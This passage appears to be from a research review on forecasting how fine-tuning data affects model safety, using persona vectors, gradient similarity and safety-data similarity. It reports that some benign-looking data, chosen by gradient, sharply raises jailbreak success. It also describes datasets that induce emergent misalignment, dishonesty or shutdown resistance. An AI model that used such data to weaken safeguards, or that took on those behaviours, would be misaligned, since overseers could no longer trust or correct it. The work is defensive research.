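Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this step on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They wrote wrong but harmless answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted each subject's answers into five levels of wrongness. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

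Projecting the data onto eight persona vectors gave some indication of which traits would shift during fine-tuning. Within each subject, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the level of wrongness, and these three traits shifted most. Arithmetic has nothing to do with machiavellianism, so the projections can detect a trait unrelated to the data's subject. The evidence is partly circular, though, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used persona vectors to measure the trait shifts, instead of scoring each trait in the model's answers.

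Across all 20 datasets, which covered different subjects, the projection onto dishonesty had a correlation of only 0.05 with misalignment, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. A developer would have had to know in advance which trait to trust. The low figure for dishonesty may understate how well the method works, because the subjects started from different baselines and these projections were plain averages that did not subtract the model's own answers. Subtracting them should remove much of that difference.

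A harder test used pairs of datasets containing the same false claim, for example that Britain voted to remain in the European Union. In each pair, one dataset came from a model instructed to assert the claim, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the instructions and the story before training. Training on the instructed answers caused more misalignment than training on the other answers for all 12 claims on one set of test questions and for 11 on another.

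Persona vectors mostly failed to show which dataset was worse. Both false datasets had higher projections than matched true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method detected that something was false, while two content filters flagged at most 2.25% of either dataset. But the two datasets had similar projections on most traits. The exception was sycophancy, which was higher in the instructed answers for all seven claims the researchers screened. They suspect this reflects the instruction to assert the claim rather than the misalignment it causes. Even if the difference is real, I doubt anyone would have predicted broad misalignment from a slightly higher sycophancy score.

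A simpler measurement, which doesn't involve directions, also predicted misalignment in the first experiment. The lower the probability the starting model assigned to the wrong answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them, with correlations above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions. Each subject provides only a few data points, so a single correlation would be weak evidence, but the pattern appeared in all four subjects. This measurement can't separate the paired datasets either, because the starting model assigns a claim the same probability whichever dataset it comes from.

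### The gradient of a training example

Gradients allow a more direct forecast. The dot product used to test whether two objectives conflict can also compare the gradient of a training example with that of an unsafe answer. A positive dot product here indicates a conflict with safety, because a small training step on the example makes the unsafe answer more likely. Summing the dot products over a dataset gives a forecast for the whole dataset, at least for the first step.

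The gradient already corrects for the model's own answers. If we sample answers from the model, their gradients average to zero, so only data that differ from what the model would generate push it in a consistent direction.

The main obstacle is size, because each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, use only the last four blocks of layers and compress the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 numbers. These form two vectors, $u$ and $v$, whose product $uv^\top$ approximates a smaller version of the gradient. The similarity between two examples is then

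$$s = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$$

with one term per matrix. As with the cosine between two rank-1 updates, a matrix contributes much only if the gradients match in both what they read and what they write. The method processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

### Removing harmful examples before training

Gradient similarity can find harmless-looking data that weaken safety. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 100 benign examples, chosen with a gradient measure, raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

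They reversed the idea to make training safer. They scored every example in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by its similarity to a collection of unsafe answers, removed the 20% most similar, and trained three small models on the rest. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs, for an automated jailbreak that appends optimised text to harmful requests.

| Model | All data (%) | 20% removed by a language model judge (%) | 20% removed by gradient similarity (%) |
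|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

This is a forecast because the scores came from a model that had not been trained on the data. It also worked across model families, since Reddy and colleagues computed all the gradients with a smaller Qwen model. The judge's ratings of how unsafe each example looked barely helped.

The ranking is less reliable further down. Removing 40% of the data brought Llama's attack success rate back to 39%. The removed 20% also included about 40% of the examples in two subsets built largely around harmful requests, and some of these examples were plain refusals. An example that teaches a model to refuse should have a low score, so the score seems to reflect an example's topic as well as what it teaches. Reddy and colleagues also tried an earlier method that might correct for this, because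 it subtracts each example's similarity to safe answers to the same harmful requests, but it reduced attack success less.

Choosing data by gradient can't remove all of the risk, since even the least conflicting examples raised the attack success rate above 50% in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

### Gradients and emergent misalignment

The filter looks for examples that act like unsafe answers. Forecasting conflict is often harder because it requires connecting data about one subject to behaviour in another. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 6,000 examples of insecure code, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 matched examples of secure code. They scored each example by its average gradient similarity to harmful answers that the misaligned models gave to questions unrelated to code.

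The results are given as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. If two insecure examples score 5 and 3, and two secure ones score 4 and 1, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means secure examples tend to score higher.

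| Model used for the gradients | AUC before training on insecure code | AUC after training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The 0.865 is high, but it comes from a model that had already trained on the insecure code. A developer deciding whether to use the data would have only the figures in the first column. Even those figures depend on harmful answers from the misaligned models, which the developer would not yet have.

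With this many examples, the sampling error of an AUC is only about 0.005, so chance in the choice of code examples is unlikely to explain the 0.431. Before training, the Mistral model tended to rank secure code as more dangerous than insecure code. Among smaller versions of the Qwen model, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, so too small a model doesn't explain the 0.552 at 32 billion.

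The scores also did not transfer reliably between models. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Qwen model's gradients with harmful answers written by the misaligned Mistral model, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so secure code scored higher in about three of every four pairs. The opposite combination worked well, with an AUC of 0.832. The researchers suggest that the link between insecure code and general misbehaviour is more specific to each model than the link their filter uses. That seems likely, but developers still have no way to know beforehand which kind of link they are dealing with.

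Gradient similarity predicts even ordinary learning only moderately well. Reddy and colleagues used it to predict which mathematics questions a model would newly answer correctly after training on mathematics, with an AUC of 0.684.

### Separating the effect of the data from general drift

A forecast made at the starting weights can look accurate for the wrong reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a first-order estimate at the starting weights to predict how far fine-tuning on insecure code would move a model on each of many test prompts. The correlation between predicted and actual movement was about 0.79 after only 20 training steps and stayed there until step 375.

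This is some evidence against the theory that harmful training starts orthogonal to the directions that matter and then curves into them. If that had happened here, the estimate should have failed early. But the theory was meant to explain the loss of refusals, and the study measured a different outcome.

The estimate was also hardly specific to insecure code. Training on a control dataset of similar code in an educational context doesn't cause emergent misalignment, yet the estimate from each dataset predicted the movement caused by the other dataset nearly as well as the movement caused by its own. The estimate mostly captured how easily the model moves on each prompt, whatever the training data. Ong and colleagues found the same for steering, where the size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour being measured.

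Traits can also drift when the data contain nothing about them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how often models named particular animals as favourites while training on data with no intended preference. Some preferences rose, others fell, and some spiked and then returned to normal. Preferences that were common at the start fluctuated most, and the correlation between initial frequency and fluctuation was 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another. Researchers should therefore check whether a forecast of a trait shift beats one based only on how common the trait was beforehand, and should compare the shift itself with the shift that neutral data produce.

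In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training answers, so there is no fixed dataset to examine. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tracks changes in sycophancy with a covariance formula related to Lu and Jiang's. The formula needs the updated model's probabilities, so it can't predict a change before it happens.

### Similarity between safety data and later training data

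Developers who have a model's safety-training data can compare it with the data for the next task. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether this comparison predicts how well refusals survive fine-tuning.

The researchers took four Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models without safety training. For each later task, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose activations had the highest average cosine similarity with those of the task data, and an equal number with the lowest. They trained each model on one of these sets and then fine-tuned it on the task. Two tasks were ordinary, and the other two used small datasets chosen to damage safety.

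By my count, the models with similar safety data gave harmful answers more often after fine-tuning in 31 of 32 comparisons, by 6 percentage points on average. The exception was Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on openly harmful answers.

But most of that gap existed before the later fine-tuning. The table gives the average difference in the share of harmful answers between models with similar and dissimilar safety data.

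| Model | Gap before later fine-tuning (points) | Gap afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 4.6 |

On average, the gap grew only from 4.5 to 6 points, and in Gemma-2-9B it shrank. The dissimilar examples may have been better safety data. Llama-2-7B is the cleanest comparison because its versions started almost equally safe, and there the effect was small. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could use similarity to choose which version of a model to train on a customer's data, but measuring each version's safety beforehand might work nearly as well.

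The direction of the effect is also not obvious from geometry. Similar activations show that two datasets involve related inputs, but training on one could either reinforce or overwrite what the model learned from the other. Overwriting apparently occurred in this study, but it might not with other safety data or tasks.

### Comparing 28 measures on merged models

Unlike these experiments, *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients directly with angles and overlaps, for merging fine-tuned models. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of CLIP, an image model, on each of 20 classification tasks. They merged the models for all 190 pairs of tasks with five methods and measured how much of the original accuracy each merged model kept on its two tasks.

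For each merging method, a weighted sum of 28 measures was fitted to predict the accuracy kept after merging. The validation was stricter than most: all 19 pairs involving one task were left out, the weights were fitted on the remaining pairs and used to predict the missing ones, and this was repeated for each of the 20 tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.54 for one CLIP model and 0.65 for the other, which corresponds to roughly 30% and 42% of the variance.

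They then removed one type of measure at a time. The table gives the resulting change in correlation, averaged over the merging methods.

| Type of measure removed | Number of measures | Change, ViT-B/16 | Change, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 6 | −0.149 | −0.131 |
| Subspace overlap | 6 | −0.045 | −0.014 |
| Activations | 4 | +0.002 | −0.059 |
| Distances and angles between updates | 5 | −0.008 | −0.013 |
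| Effective rank | 7 | +0.020 | +0.012 |

Gradient measures were the only type whose removal did substantial harm in both models. Subspace overlap helped somewhat, while distances and angles between updates added almost nothing. The ablation could understate the value of angles, because most of the effective-rank measures are calculated from the lengths of the two updates and the angle between them, so they still contain information about the angle after it is removed. But even on its own, the cosine between updates had a correlation of at most 0.08 with the accuracy kept, for any merging method on ViT-B/16.

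Zhou and colleagues conclude that "gradient alignment" is the most fundamental signal, but the cosine between gradients was as weak a signal as the cosine between updates. The distance between gradients was the useful measure, and it depends heavily on their lengths. For example, the gradients (4, 0) and (1, 0) point in the same direction but are 3 apart, while (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions but are only 2 apart, so distance would rank the opposing pair as safer to merge.

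The lengths of the gradients may therefore matter more than the conflict between them. Zhou and colleagues computed the gradients on models that had already finished fine-tuning, where a large gradient could mean that training had not settled or that accuracy is sensitive to small changes in the weights. Either could make a model hard to merge with any other model. They also penalised large gradients during fine-tuning, which shrank the gradients rather than aligning them. Merged models then kept slightly more of their accuracy, by 0.41 percentage points on average.

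Merging resembles joint training for two alignment properties because one set of weights has to serve two purposes, and performance on both can suffer. But a merged image model never has to perform both tasks on the same input. It can recognise a handwritten digit without getting a satellite photograph wrong, whereas a model that refuses a dangerous request is less helpful to the person who made it. The study also averages accuracy over both tasks, so its predictions don't show which task gets worse. And because its method needs two finished models, the study supports using gradients to decide which models to merge, but not to decide what to train.

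The results also depended on how the models were merged. On average, two merging methods shared 64% of their five most important measures, and some measures predicted success for one method and failure for another. Steering, later fine-tuning and joint training differ at least as much as the merging methods do, so a measure that works for one may fail for the others.

### Properties that nobody named in advance

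Persona projections need a vector for each trait, and gradient scores need examples of each unwanted behaviour, so neither can detect a property that nobody thought to include. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) tries to avoid this limitation by searching, without labels, for update directions that many training examples share. It extracted such directions from the gradients of 5,000 documents and used them to steer five behaviours. Someone would still have to work out what each direction does and whether it is a problem.

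Another approach is to read the data and guess its effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a dataset for teaching business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest. The paper collects 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but have an unexpected side effect on one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown.

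Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers 64 datasets and asked them to predict a side effect. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. These figures depend on the mix of datasets, because Ye and colleagues chose some to be more surprising than others. The task also differs from ranking insecure code above secure code, where gradients at the starting weights reached an AUC of at most 0.59.

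Still, 86% is a high baseline for a method that needs no access to the model's weights. The content filters that missed the false claims in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment looked for harmful text, which is a much easier task than predicting what the text will teach. Running persona projections and gradient scores on Ye and colleagues' datasets would show whether they catch side effects that a capable reader misses.
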